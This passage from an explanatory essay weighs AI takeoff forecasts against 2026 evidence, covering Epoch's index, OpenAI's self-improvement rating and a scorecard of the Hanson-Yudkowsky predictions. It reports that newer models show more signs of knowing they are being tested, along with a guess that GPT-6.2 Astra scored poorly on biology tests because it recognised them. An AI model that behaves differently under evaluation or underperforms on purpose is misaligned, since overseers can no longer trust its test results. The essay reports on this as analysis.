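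The pace of progress on Epoch's index has not doubled so far. If the whole field had progressed at 1.9 times the trend of 14 points a year, the best score would have risen by about 27 points a year. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, which is a rise of about 16 points a year.

Several explanations could reconcile this with METR's estimate. Internal models from late 2026 can only affect later releases, so the index may lag. The speed-up may also be limited to companies with the best internal models. Or AI may already have been helping a lot while the remaining improvements became harder to find, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. A similar problem arises with ancestral brains, where better search or stronger selection could have hidden falling returns.

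OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in its official assessment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had a "High" rating in this category. In the tests, the model has to find out why past experiments at OpenAI failed, write faster code for a chip, and train or improve other models within a fixed budget. These tasks are real parts of AI research, but each has a checkable answer or score, and none tests whether a system can choose a worthwhile problem. Mowshowitz thinks the tests need to be combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

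Unlike the volumes of fossil skulls, AI test scores may also become less trustworthy as models improve. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic, as quoted by Denar.mk, says its newest models voice this suspicion more often than its other recent models, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz's best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra did poorly on the biology tests because it recognised them. If he is right, a flat score could hide a real improvement.

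### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about much more than the speed of takeoff, and some of their other disagreements have had time to play out.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | no |
| Would AI come before computer emulations of scanned human brains? | yes | emulations slightly more likely to come first | AI is far ahead |
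| Could separate projects easily share what their AIs learned and how they worked? | no, their designs would be too different | yes, as designs became more alike | largely yes |
| What would matter most? | better algorithms | hardware and accumulated knowledge | computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected |
| Would AI need what people already know? | not much | yes, a great deal | mixed, but current language models rely on it heavily |

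Hanson does somewhat better on the questions closest to takeoff. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the deep learning boom began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have, and computing power has driven much of the progress since. Nobody has yet found an approach that relies less on computing power, though one can still argue that better researchers would have.

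Most leading systems now use a single kind of neural network, the transformer, for text, images and speech, so an improvement to it can help many projects at once. Sharing still has limits, because developers train many models from scratch, and merging two models by averaging their weights usually requires a common starting point. But companies can also train one model on another's answers (distillation), and OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation. Yudkowsky's claim that others couldn't copy an AI's improved machinery therefore looks too strong. By late 2026, no project had pulled far ahead on Epoch's index, where Anthropic's best public model and OpenAI's were almost level, as Mowshowitz notes.

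The value of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. Language models, which are much more general, learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

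Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many more important ideas AI needed to reach human level. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, or perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected thousands of small insights. People who know the field still disagree about who was right, because one can describe the same progress as either a few simple ideas applied on a huge scale or hundreds of engineering improvements.

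In September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for against Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his firmest predictions. It is also evidence against the view that each field needs its own specialised system. But AI developed this broad ability while human researchers were still designing it and training it on ever more computing power, before the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky had expected to drive the fastest progress.

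### Predictions still open

Yudkowsky's central prediction has not been tested. In the same 2021 discussion, he was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He thought this might happen at a lower level too, but was less sure the lower the level. He distinguished this from periods, possibly at other times, when more computing power or longer training might bring large gains, and he had no firm view of how fast those gains would be. A straight line on Epoch's index up to late 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against him, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 is only weak evidence for him.

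Testing Christiano's forecast requires data on the economy rather than test scores. His definition of slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of world output, which would require growth of about 19% a year. That has not happened. Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles every month to a year, which is even further from current growth. If AI came to dominate one company's research and then the world while output kept growing at its usual few per cent a year, Christiano would be wrong even if test scores had risen smoothly.

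Byrnes's prediction is about AI systems that build up knowledge without human help. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research doesn't test that prediction, because people supervised the work and could reject bad ideas.
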